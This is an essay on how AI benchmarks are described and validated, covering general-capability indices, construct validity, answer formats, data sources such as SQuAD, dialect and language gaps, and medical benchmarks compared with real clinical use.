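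The results don't support reducing general ability to model size. When Kearns applied the transformation without adding size, he got nearly the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the transformation, rather than size, seems to have split the dominant factor. Size also explained only about 47% of the variation in that factor. If large models are better at nearly everything, that is still a general difference between models, whatever its cause.

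For each task in turn, Kearns also fitted each method on the lower 80% of that task's scores and predicted the rest. The mean squared error was 1.16 for his model, 1.47 for an established method that also uses scores on the other tasks, and 3.56 for size alone. The difference between the first two is not statistically significant, and a single task accounts for about 70% of it. Size alone predicted much worse, which favours the general reading, since scores on other tasks carried information that size did not. But all 19 tasks come from one benchmark and use multiple choice, so this is little evidence about prediction across formats.

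### An index of general capability

Epoch AI treats the general dimension as the thing to measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one number per model, using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, and a model of capability C should score

1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

on it, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score half. Few models have taken every benchmark, but enough have taken several for the method to estimate all the difficulties and capabilities together. Old, easy benchmarks and new, hard ones then share a scale, and one can compare models that never took the same test.

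Epoch AI's index uses an arbitrary scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and Epoch tells readers that a value means nothing by itself. It compares the index to an IQ test and notes that a highly specialized model may score low while being very good at its own job. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that, as with IQ, the intervals between scores follow from modelling assumptions, so equal steps need not be equal gains in ability.

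Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that the largest component of the data captures about half the variance, so a single number leaves out the rest. A model scores higher on a second, barely significant component if it does well on tasks that involve operating software, and lower if it does well on vision and very hard mathematics. The title calls this component "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it.

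The same post gives two explanations for the general dimension. In the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many unrelated abilities, but customers want all of them and developers work on each one separately. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but only the deep world gives a reason to expect good results on a test that no developer had prepared for.

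Anyone who extends a general score to an untested use therefore has to assume something close to the deep world. The Claude component and developers' spending on specialized training data are some evidence against that assumption, while progress on the undisclosed game is evidence for it. Epoch AI still listed the question as open in August 2026. More factor analysis of the same benchmarks is unlikely to answer it, because factor analysis can only find abilities on which the tests differ. The *ADELE technical blog*, from a project that rates how much of each ability a test item demands, gives this limit as one reason why earlier studies disagreed, with one finding three factors and another finding a single general one.

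### Rankings and levels

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt makes a more modest claim for benchmarks in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He argues that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another, but accuracy figures do not, even between similar datasets. His best evidence is ImageNot, an image recognition dataset that researchers built from noisy web data to match ImageNet in size but otherwise differ from it as much as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on ImageNot from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

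Some recent text benchmarks also rank models much as other tests do. *SHELF* (2026) tests models on artificial library records. Its ranking of models at classifying texts by subject had correlations of 0.88 and 0.78 with rankings on two real collections. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) compares tests written in a language with translations of MMLU, a widely used set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. For one Swedish test and the translated MMLU, Kendall's τ, a measure of how closely two rankings agree, was 0.89, and the same five models came top on both. But the paper warns that this can't show that the translation is a valid substitute, because strong models do well on most tests. A translated test could identify the best models for Swedish schoolwork even if it had no questions about Sweden.

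Hardt doubts that rankings of language models are as stable as those from the ImageNet period. Developers now train models on huge collections of web text, so a worse model may score higher if its training included more material like the test. He suggests correcting for this by training every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them.

He also worries about how tasks are combined. Suppose a ranking counts how many rivals each model beats on each task, and model Y beats model X on two tasks out of three. Y leads by 2 to 1. Now add two models that come between X and Y on the first task and below both on the others. X beats three rivals on the first task and two on each of the others, for a total of 7. Y beats none on the first and three on each of the others, for a total of 6. X now leads, although neither X nor Y has changed. A plain average of scores avoids this problem,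 but it gives more influence to tasks on which scores are widely spread.

A housing charity that wants a model to answer tenants' questions about their leases can use a stable general ranking to decide which models to try first. But neither the ranking nor a correlation between test scores shows whether any of them is accurate enough. To decide that, the charity needs to know how accurately the models answer questions about leases.

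### What "measures" means

Some of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "measures". *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts of what it takes for a test to measure an ability.

On the causal account, which the psychologist Denny Borsboom defends, a test measures an ability only if the ability exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. By this standard, the Epoch index measures general capability only if the deep explanation is right. Freiesleben thinks the standard is too demanding for current research on language models, which has mostly traced narrow behaviours, such as addition, to particular parts of a network.

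The nomological account, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955, defines an ability by its expected relations to other abilities and to observable tasks. A leading theory of human cognition, for example, relates reasoning to working memory. Relative to such a network of relations, a benchmark measures reasoning if its scores fit the network's predictions. The same theory includes a general factor and predicts that abilities correlate, so high correlations between reasoning and knowledge scores are no objection. A more serious problem is that reasoning benchmarks correlate no more strongly with one another than with knowledge benchmarks. Either the benchmarks or the network could be at fault, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first.

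The validity argument is based on Samuel Messick and Michael Kane's inferential account, so what correlated scores show depends on the conclusion someone draws from them. The index gives good support for concluding that GPT-5 is generally stronger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not for concluding that GPT-5 can advise tenants. Correlations between tests are evidence for extrapolation but not for domain definition.

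A person who says that benchmarks measure general capability may mean only that the scores fit the expected pattern, while a critic hears a claim about a cause inside the model or about everything the model can do. Freiesleben prefers the nomological account because the inferential one does little to explain what reasoning is. But his procedure still requires coverage as well as correlations. Developers first list the tasks that make up reasoning and check that their items represent those tasks, and only then compare scores across abilities. The order matters because two tests that both leave out deductive arguments can still agree perfectly about every model.

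## Describing the task, the answer format and the data source

To check whether items represent a task, developers need a statement of the task that is separate from the items. *Targeting the Benchmark* (Schlangen, 2020) defines a language task as a mapping from inputs to outputs or actions, with natural language on at least one side. Developers can specify this mapping intensionally, by stating the task in words such as "describe this image", or extensionally, with a dataset of examples that each pair an input with a correct output.

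To turn a task description into a dataset, someone has to instruct the people who write or label the items. In Schlangen's example for entailment, annotators judge whether sentence B could normally also describe a situation that sentence A describes well. The word "normally" settles some cases that "entails" leaves open, such as the burrito example.

A dataset that contains only pictures of giraffes, each with an accurate description, is a poor example of image description in general, but it may be a good example of giraffe image description. The developers could therefore fix the mismatch by adding other pictures or by narrowing the stated task to giraffes.

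Schlangen uses another giraffe example to show how a dataset can fail its task in a less visible way. In a hypothetical test of yes/no questions about pictures, the answer is yes whenever the question mentions a giraffe and no otherwise, so a system could get full marks without using the pictures. Something similar happened with the first large dataset for answering questions about images, released in 2015. Systems without access to the images performed competitively, and in 2017 other researchers built a less biased dataset for the same task. They could call it the same task because its description in words had not changed.

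### Naming the capabilities

People value some tasks, such as translation and search, for their own sake. Hardly anyone needs a machine to compare sentences about burritos, so a benchmark task of this kind gets its value from what it reveals about an ability. Schlangen sets out the argument that developers usually leave implicit. To be good at a task T, an agent must have a set of capabilities C_T. Competent users of a language have a set of capabilities C_L. If

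C_T ⊆ C_L

then a model that does T well has captured part of competent language use, which is what the field wants to model. The argument only works if developers name the capabilities in C_T, since nobody can otherwise check whether they belong to C_L.

The connection between a task and the capability it is meant to test can fail in several ways. The task may not require the capability at all, as when a system answers questions about pictures it has not seen. Such a result is first of all evidence of a problem with the dataset, and a better dataset may restore the connection. Schlangen adds that people may still need the capability even where a model does not, because they would never notice the statistical pattern that the model exploits. Anyone who claims that a task "requires" some skill should therefore say whether they mean for people or for models.

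The named capability may also be too vague to be wrong. The claim that a task involves working out the grammatical structure of a sentence is worth making because it could turn out to be false, whereas every task trivially involves the capability to do that task. The paper that introduced MNLI, one of the GLUE datasets, lists word meaning, quantifiers, tense, belief and several other things that a model must handle. This list is much better than "understanding", but it leaves open how much of each capability the task covers. An entailment test, for example, may need only a small part of what speakers know about tense.

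Some tasks require abilities that are not part of general language understanding. Graduate chemistry questions, for example, require knowledge that most competent English speakers lack. A good score on them is therefore evidence about chemistry as well as language, and a bad score may have nothing to do with language.

Finally, a model has to be able to apply what it has learned about a capability on one task to other tasks. Schlangen points out that this depends on the model, so careful task design cannot guarantee it. When he wrote, developers typically trained a model on one part of a benchmark and tested it on another, so a high score showed mainly that this kind of model could learn the capability from that dataset. Current models often work from instructions alone, so their scores are better evidence of transfer, provided the test items were not in their training data.

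Schlangen notes that nobody has an account of how language competence divides into capabilities that a system could learn separately, or of whether it divides at all. There is therefore no agreed list of the members of C_L. I would not expect the argument to prove that any particular benchmark is valuable, but it does imply that developers need to write down which capabilities they think the task requires, specifically enough that somebody could show them to be wrong.

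### The answer format

Format affects how strongly benchmarks correlate, but the more basic reason to describe it is that a change of format changes what the system has to do. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, put the difference formally. Let A(Q) be the set of all correct answers to a question Q. In a free-response test, the system receives Q and must produce some answer R with

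R ∈ A(Q)

In a multiple-choice test, the system receives a question Q with one correct answer a and several wrong ones w₁, …, wₙ, and must pick out a. It has more information and less to do than if it had to produce the answer itself, because it only has to tell a from the wrong options.

A language model can sometimes choose the right option without seeing the question. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to do this on MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question. It scored 41%, compared with 23% without the special training and 10% for guessing. This shows that the right options differ systematically from the wrong ones, but not that models use the difference when they also see the question.

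To measure the effect of format, researchers gave models the same questions with and without answer options. Another language model compared each free answer with the reference answer, and its verdicts agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. The comparison covered 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 science questions from GPQA-Diamond. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell by over 20% without the options, and the best models scored 60%. Model rankings also changed, in some cases by a statistically significant amount.

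These figures apply to a selected set of questions. Many multiple-choice questions make no sense without their options ("Which of the following is true?"), and others have several good answers. Removing these questions cut the datasets by more than half and left a larger share of science and mathematics questions. The comparison is fair for the questions that remained, but it doesn't measure how the format affects questions that can't be asked in both formats.

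In a newer comparison, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots about BBC stories published the same day, mostly with five options per question. They also asked one day's questions without options, which gave 850 pairs of answers. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and 70.2% to 71.1% without, depending on which of three language models graded the answers.

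Guessing explains little of this gap. If a chatbot knows a share k of the answers and otherwise picks an option at random, its multiple-choice accuracy is

k + (1 − k)/5

An accuracy of 86.9% then gives k ≈ 83.6%, so lucky guesses add only about 3 points out of 16. The options probably also help by showing how specific the answer should be and by giving a chatbot with web search extra words to search for.

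The weakest chatbot lost 22 points and the strongest lost 11 to 13, but the ranking of the six stayed the same. This need not contradict Chandak and colleagues, who compared 17 models, because 17 models form 136 pairs that could change places, while six form only 15.

Free-response questions are not always harder than multiple choice. *ClinEdge* (2026), a benchmark of unusual medical cases, gave seven models six cases in both formats. In 16 of the 42 pairs of verdicts, the model passed in only one format, ten times with free response and six times with multiple choice. Six of those ten came from a single case about the neck, which one model passed as multiple choice and all seven passed as free response. *ClinEdge* treats the 16 differences as proof of a format effect, but a model that answers the same question twice in the same format may also pass once and fail once. Attributing all 16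 to the format would require knowing how often that happens.

A description of the format should state what the system receives, including any answer options, what form its answer takes, and who or what marks it. It should also state which tools the system can use. When Suzgun and colleagues turned off web search, accuracy fell by 31% to 46%, a larger effect than removing the answer options.

### The data source

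The texts and questions in a test come from particular people at a particular time, and a description should record at least the following.

- **Language and variety.** "English" covers the English of Lagos, Singapore and Chicago.
- **Genre.** An encyclopedia article and a product review can cover the same kettle in very different ways.
- **Period.** Words, facts and spelling conventions change, and a model may have seen much more text from some years than from others.
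- **Writers.** The people who wrote the texts are often not the people who wrote the questions, and a third group may have supplied the answers.
- **Collection.** Writers given a passage and an hourly wage produce different questions from people who want to know something.

The data source is easy to neglect. Bowman and Dahl describe how each collection method skews the items, so a reader needs to know which one the developers used. Questions that people type into a product reflect what they believe the product can do. Experts tend to write items about phenomena that researchers already study. Crowdworkers, who do small paid jobs online, often produce repetitive and easy items.

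In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (2018), Emily Bender and Batya Friedman propose that every language dataset come with a standard account of its origins. A data statement explains why the developers chose the texts and identifies the language variety with a standard code and a prose description. It gives the age, gender, ethnicity, first language and social position of the speakers or writers, and similar facts about the annotators. It also covers the genre and topic, when and where people produced the language, whether they spoke or wrote it, whether it was spontaneous or edited, and its intended audience. Bender and Friedman want a long version to accompany the dataset and a short one for later papers that use it.

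The other scheme comes from HELM, or *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a Stanford project that tested many models on many datasets. HELM calls each test condition a scenario and describes it by task, domain and language. The domain covers what kind of text it is, who wrote it or whom it concerns, and when it dates from. "Domain" here is much narrower than the target domain of a validity argument.

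HELM's scheme is less detailed than a data statement, but it makes datasets easy to compare and helps readers notice combinations that no dataset covers. It doesn't record how people collected the questions, and it treats the answer format as part of how testers prompt the model, so a developer who adopts it would need to add the collection method and the answer format. A data statement describes the language and the people but not the task a system has to perform.

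### What SQuAD asks a system to do

The 2016 Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) tests whether a system can select a span of words in a Wikipedia paragraph to answer a question that a crowdworker wrote about that paragraph. People usually describe it less exactly, as a test of reading comprehension. Most of the details below come from Miller, Krauth and colleagues, who had to reconstruct the procedure to repeat it for *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020).

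| Part of the description | SQuAD, version 1.1 |
|---|---|
| Task | Answer a question from a paragraph that contains the answer |
| Format | A paragraph and a question as input, a span of words from the paragraph as output |
| Scoring | Exact match, or F1 (word overlap), with answers that people gave |
| Language and genre | English encyclopedia text, without pictures or tables |
| Period | Wikipedia articles as they stood by mid-2016 |
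| Writers | Wikipedia's editors for the paragraphs, crowdworkers for the questions and answers |
| Collection | One worker wrote and answered up to five questions per paragraph, and at least two others answered them again |

F1 gives partial credit. In one of Miller and colleagues' own items, the passage states that a family could almost field "a full baseball team", and the question asks for the sport. The stored answer is "baseball". A system that selects "full baseball team" has found every word of the answer, but only one of its three words is right. F1 combines these two shares:

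F1 = 2 × (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 + 1) = 0.5

The exact match score for the same answer is 0.

The exact description also includes details that the label "reading comprehension" leaves out. The system never has to summarize, combine two documents or explain anything in its own words. The question writer had just read the paragraph and knew that it contained an answer, whereas a tenant with a question about a lease does not know whether the lease answers it. A second version of SQuAD later added unanswerable questions.

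### The same test with other texts

Miller and colleagues asked how much the data source matters when everything else stays the same. They repeated SQuAD's procedure with new Wikipedia articles, *New York Times* articles from 2015, Reddit posts from January 2016, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They used the original instructions, interface and worker qualifications, adjusted the pay for inflation, and matched the lengths of the passages. Then they tested over 100 systems from the SQuAD leaderboard on the new data.

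When a system scores worse on a new test, there are three possible reasons. With R̂ again for observed error and R for expected error, let S and D be the original test and its population, and S′ and D′ the new ones. Then

R̂_S − R̂_S′ = (R̂_S − R_D) + (R_D − R_D′) + (R_D′ − R̂_S′)

The first bracket measures how far years of competition have fitted systems to the old test in particular. The second measures the effect of changing the population, and the third measures random variation from drawing the new sample, which is small when the test has thousands of items. The new Wikipedia test keeps the population nearly constant, so a large drop in scores on it would point to fitting.

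| New test set | Average drop for systems (F1 points) | Average drop for people (F1 points) | Gain per point gained on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 |
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 |

The small drop on Wikipedia shows that four years of competition had not made the test unreliable. The large drops on Reddit and Amazon are therefore mostly due to the texts and the questions people ask about them. The human scores in the table are the researchers' own, obtained after they practised on 500 training items. These scores stayed above 90 on all four new sets, so bad questions cannot explain why the systems did so much worse.

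It is less clear what makes reviews hard. Miller and colleagues compared the test sets by type of answer, by how far the grammar of the question differs from that of the passage, and by the reasoning each question needs. They found some differences. For example, about 19% of the Amazon questions they sampled needed world knowledge to connect the wording of the question with that of the passage, compared with 8% in SQuAD. But when they reweighted each system's scores for each kind of reasoning to match the new mixture, they could predict almost none of the drop. Readers of a description that listed only these skills would have had no reason to expect the drop, so the description should also have a separate entry for the data source.

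The last column of the table is more encouraging for users of SQuAD, because systems that did better on SQuAD generally did better on every new source. Each extra point on SQuAD went with about 1.36 extra points on Amazon, so the gap between the two scores was largest for weak systems. One early system fell from 77.2 on SQuAD to 56.2 on Amazon, while BERT fell from 92.7 to 80.8. There were exceptions, such as XLNet, which led on SQuAD but lost nearly 10 F1 points on the newspaper questions, far more than systems with similar SQuAD scores.

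### Whether current models still lose accuracy

Those systems date from 2020 or earlier and were trained on SQuAD. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, a follow-up by Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, covered over 350 models and 16 datasets. It found that models that answered from instructions, or from a few examples in the prompt, held up better on unfamiliar data. Since people now mostly use language models in this way, the drops in the table describe the older systems and are not a forecast for current ones.

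Genre still seems to matter for some models. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, Lai (2026) asked four models whether genuine news stories were fake. GPT-5.2 wrongly rejected entertainment stories 8.8 percentage points more often than hard news, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so 10.1 points more often. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable difference. Rewriting the stories in the other genre's style changed little, so the two affected models seem to react to more than tone. Some of their errors came from treating claims about private lives as impossible to verify, rather than from failing to read the story.

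*Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-5.6 Terra handles dialects of English as an email assistant. A rule-based program added grammatical features of Indian, Singaporean, Nigerian or Black South African English to 400 questions about people's emails. Accuracy was 92.8% on the original questions and fell by between 2.6 points (Singaporean) and 3.9 points (Indian). For Indian English, that means about 50% more errors. The search step still found the right email nearly as often as before, so most of the loss arose when the model read the question and answered it.

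Results were less consistent on the two tests that had the assistant carry out tasks. Indian English lowered the score by 14.7 points on one test and by a statistically insignificant 1.9 on the other, while Black South African English made no clear difference on either. Across all three tests, 7 of the 12 dialect results were significant at the 5% level, compared with an average of fewer than one expected by chance. The overall effect is probably real, but any single figure could be misleading.

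The program also added every dialect feature it could, so the text uses dialect more heavily than most people do in writing. Chen and colleagues call it a stress test and make no claims about actual speakers. However, models also did consistently worse on Indian than on US English in a 2025 study of real conversations by Srirag, Sahoo and Joshi, which *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026) describes.

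Chen and colleagues found that hinting at a request instead of stating it lowered scores by 22.4 points on one of the task-based tests, a larger effect than dialect had. Formal wording lowered them by 13.9 points. A data source description that names the variety of English but not the style of the requests would leave out these effects.

The gaps between languages are often larger, but their causes take some work to find. In the news study by Suzgun and colleagues, accuracy was 79.3% in Hindi and between 88.9% and 91.3% in the other five languages. The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi, and their typical mistake was to find an English source that gave a different figure from the Hindi article, so the lower score is weak evidence that they read Hindi badly. Across all languages, failing to find the right source caused over 70% of errors, and misreading the right source caused about 3%. The BBC's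 Hindi service also covers more local and educational news, which the chatbots were less accurate on in every language.

*AfrIFact* (2026) gives models both a claim to check and the evidence, which reduces the role of search. GPT-5.2 still scored about 98% to 99% in English and an average of 82% to 83% in ten African languages, with a low of about 71% in Swahili. However, the model did better in Oromo and Twi without the evidence, so part of the gap between English and the African languages may come from the evidence or the labels rather than from the model's grasp of the language.

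Models can differ widely in how well they translate. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash scored 91.0 on languages with plenty of available text and 75.4 on African and South American languages with little. The next best model on the second group scored 43.7. However, the gap between well-resourced languages and those with little text is closing. *M-GATE* (2026) found that average translation scores for languages with little text rose from 0.33 to 0.51 over successive models, and the best recent models reached about 0.74. Scores for well-resourced languages rose only from 0.82 to 0.85, partly because they had less room to improve.

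Some multilingual results look much better. The top model on Artificial Analysis' *Global-MMLU-Lite Benchmark*, which includes Swahili, Yoruba and Burmese, scores 93.2%. But this is an average over 16 languages, most of them widely written, and the questions are multiple choice. A model could reach that average and still score 20 points lower in one language than in the rest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 acknowledges that "Output quality varies by language."

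Current models still lose accuracy when the language source changes. They lose a few points on dialects in simple question answering and much more on some languages. The size of the loss depends on the model and the task, so a developer can't apply a correction from another benchmark.

### Gains that carry over

Bowman and Dahl propose the criterion that any clear improvement on a valid benchmark should lead to similar improvements on any other valid and reasonable data for the same task and language domain. The word "reasonable" rules out tests made up of examples that a model got wrong.

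SQuAD does well by this criterion when it is described exactly. The new Wikipedia set had the same task, format and source, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of 0.92 points on the new one. Miller and colleagues also found gains that did not carry over. Three systems scored higher on SQuAD's public development set than their official test scores would suggest, and their developers had trained them on that development set.

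Under the loose description, questions about kitchen products are also valid data for reading comprehension. Gains on SQuAD carried over to these questions, but the average system scored 17.4 points lower on them. The criterion only requires improvements to carry over, so a benchmark can meet it even if its scores greatly overstate how well a system reads reviews.

The criterion also depends on how developers word the description. Bowman and Dahl count the input and output format as part of the task, so a gain on a multiple-choice test need not carry over to a free-response version, which is a different task. Similarly, developers who write "English" accept questions in Nigerian English as a fair check on their gains, while those who write "standard American English" avoid that check but can claim less.

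## Describing the application

The application entry in a test description states what decision the scores will inform, such as whether to admit a student or buy a system. Developers should identify this decision early because it determines which items are relevant, which errors matter most, and whether to test a model alone or with the people who will use it.

Suppose a hospital wants a model to draft discharge summaries, and a health service wants one to tell callers how urgently they need care. Both might ask for a test of medical language. The hospital needs test items with long, cluttered notes, and would treat an invented allergy as a serious error. The health service needs items with short, vague messages from worried people. For the service, telling someone with a brain bleed to stay home is a far worse error than sending a healthy person to hospital.

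### Working back from university study

Lyle Bachman and Adrian Palmer's *Language Testing in Practice* (1996) defines the target language use domain as the tasks that test takers are likely to meet outside the test and to which testers want their conclusions to apply. This domain is the part of the target domain that exists before anyone writes a test.

The TOEFL shows how much work it takes to describe such a domain. *Building a Validity Argument* (Chapelle, Enright and Jamieson, 2008) documents a major revision of the test. Universities use the TOEFL mainly for admission and placement, so the relevant domain is the English that students need at a university that teaches in English. To find out what that English is like, researchers collected a large sample of it. According to *A Comparison of Spoken and Written Language Use* (Kyle, Choe and colleagues, 2021), the sample covers lectures,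 office hours, textbooks and course packs in a range of disciplines, and is an important foundation for the test.

A test writer who starts from the phrase "academic English" would probably think of lectures and textbooks but might forget office hours. A student who can follow every lecture may still not understand a professor explaining during office hours what to change in an essay.

The designers also noticed that students rarely use one skill at a time, since they usually write about things they have read or heard. The revised test therefore included integrated tasks, in which people read a passage, listened to a lecture on the same subject, and wrote about both. The Center for Applied Linguistics' *TOEFL Users' Perceptions, Beliefs, and Attitudes Toward the TOEFL iBT* describes how researchers checked this design by asking students, teachers and administrators whether the tasks resembled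 university work.

Starting from the decision a test will inform helps developers judge which items are relevant. A conversation about ordering dinner may suit a test for tourists, but it is weak evidence about whether someone can study chemistry in English. Items can also become less relevant as teaching changes. Kyle and colleagues compared the language of traditional and online teaching because a domain description based on lecture halls may no longer fit how students learn.

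### Exam questions as tests of medical models

Developers of medical benchmarks have often started from existing items. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) looked at the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years. About 60% of the studies used public benchmarks based on medical exams. The most common was MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. A typical item describes a patient in a paragraph and asks for the diagnosis or the right drug.

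The licensing exam has a clear application, which is to check that people have the basic knowledge they need before they practise medicine. Researchers have compared doctors' exam scores with their later professional success, which gives some evidence for this use. Alaa and colleagues argue that this evidence does not automatically apply to language models. For example, examiners can assume that a candidate has met patients during training, but a model has not.

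They propose that researchers test medical benchmarks against hospital records, and they tried this with MedQA. They took the correct answer to each question, which was either a drug or a diagnosis, and converted it to a standard medical code. They then searched the records of a large academic medical centre for ten doctors' notes in which the same drug or diagnosis appeared under "Assessment and Plan". This gave each exam question ten real cases that, in principle, required the same knowledge. Their measure of how well the exam predicts performance on real cases is

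α = P(correct on the real case | correct on the exam question)

If the exam were a perfect predictor, α would be close to 1. For the seven models in Alaa and colleagues' results, α ranged from 0.29 to 0.56, and each model's α was little higher than its accuracy on all the real cases. They conclude that a correct exam answer does not strongly predict a correct clinical decision.

That comparison makes the exam look less informative than it was, because the overall accuracy already includes the cases that α describes. It is fairer to compare α with β, the accuracy on cases matched to questions that the model got wrong. If p is the model's accuracy on MedQA and r its accuracy on all the real cases, then

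r = pα + (1 − p)β

and β follows from the published figures, assuming that every question has the same number of cases.

| Model | MedQA | All real cases | Cases whose exam question it got right (α) | Cases whose exam question it got wrong (β, calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | about 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | about 26% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | about 39% |
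| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | about 11% |

PMY MedLlama was about five times as accurate on the matched cases when it had answered the exam question correctly. GPT-4's accuracy was almost the same either way, but it often gave no answer when it had to work from real notes, so its result is hard to interpret.

The evidence against using MedQA to choose a model is stronger. Across the seven models, the rank correlation between MedQA and the real cases is about zero. GPT-4 scored highest on MedQA according to the paper's text, but PMY MedLlama scored higher in its figures. Seven models is a small sample, and the matching was rough, as Alaa and colleagues acknowledge. For example, two patients can both need aspirin for different reasons. Still, a hospital that chose the model with the top MedQA score would have missed the one that did best on the hospital's own notes.

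Alaa and colleagues also compared the content of the questions and the notes. MedQA has too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment. Its case descriptions mention far fewer medical concepts than real notes do, because exam writers leave out whatever isn't needed for the answer. This means the exam writers have already decided what to ignore, which is part of a doctor's job.

The models in that study are old, but newer ones still score lower on applying medical knowledge to a patient than on the knowledge itself. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested ten models on 1,536 Chinese-language items written by physicians. The models scored between 0.975 and 0.997 on knowledge of clinical guidelines, but only between 0.182 and 0.447 on scenarios based on real laboratory results. They were fairly good at finding the relevant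 facts about the patient (0.770 on average) and poor at matching them with evidence (0.165) or making recommendations (0.160). The scoring may be stricter for the scenarios, so the size of the drop is hard to interpret. But the models' rankings also changed, and their guideline scores are all within about two points of each other, so those scores are little help in choosing between models.

Hospitals are often reluctant to share records, so Alaa and colleagues suggest that hospitals run public benchmarks themselves and publish only how well the results agree with their own data. This seems practical, but it would validate a benchmark only for helping doctors who write notes, and many people who ask a language model about their health have no doctor with them.

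### When patients use the model

Andrew Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmarks, and colleagues at the University of Oxford studied this second use in a randomized trial. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. According to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026), the researchers first gave the scenarios directly to three models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. They then recruited 1,298 people in Britain. Some used one of the models to work out what was wrong and what to do, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine or the National Health Service website.

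| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People who used a model chose the right next step no more often than the control group, and they were worse at identifying the condition. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that people who used search engines identified the condition more than 40% of the time, a statistically significant difference from those who used a model.

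The difference between the two columns matters as much as the difference between the two rows. Someone with a severe headache mainly has to decide whether to go to hospital, and the models alone got such decisions right only 56.3% of the time. The models' 94.9% score on identifying the condition would have been about 51 points too high as a prediction of how often people would act correctly. About 39 of those points come from asking about the condition instead of the next step, and about 12 from leaving out the people. Test items about the next step would therefore have removed most of the error, even without participants.

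The rest of the gap came from the conversations. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) lists three difficulties: people didn't know what information the model needed, small changes in wording produced very different answers, and people struggled to tell good advice from bad when they received both. Two participants described the same brain bleed to GPT-4o, and both mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told the one who reported the "worst headache ever" to seek immediate care, and advised the one who called the headache "terrible" to lie down in a dark room.

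The participants were acting out scenarios they had read, so they may have tried less hard or described their symptoms less well than people who were actually ill. The models were the best available in late 2024, but better ones have since come out.

### Whether newer studies differ

The most encouraging newer evidence comes from Google's *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), in which 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app accepted an invitation to discuss their own symptoms with an AI agent. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of five versions of the agent. One let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do, and the other four interviewed the user before giving their final list of possible diagnoses. The interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average.

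To compare the agent with doctors, the researchers took 517 people who had later reported a diagnosis from a health professional. Clinicians read the same conversations and wrote their own lists of five possible diagnoses. The agent's list included the right diagnosis significantly more often than the clinicians' lists did.

These results look very different from Oxford's, but Breda and colleagues measured whether the agent's list included the right diagnosis, while the Oxford team measured what people concluded after talking to the model. The Google study also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the agent helped anyone make a better decision. Its model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, dates from around the same time as the Oxford models, so a newer generation of AI is unlikely to explain the improvement from interviewing. That improvement suggests that developers can fix part of the communication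 problem by changing how the model runs the conversation.

Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, tested three models in July 2026 with four scripted patients. One patient began with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" and only later mentioned having diabetes and skipping insulin. In 9 of 12 conversations, the model gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. After the researchers added a short instruction to ask first, this happened in none of the 12, but two of the three models still didn't ask the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medication in their first reply.

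Four scripts can show that this happens but can't measure how often, and early advice isn't always harmful. But they show what a ready-made case description leaves out. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study in which doctors reached the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new outpatients from the referral letter and the patient's history alone. Much of the work of diagnosis is therefore already done when a test supplies the history.

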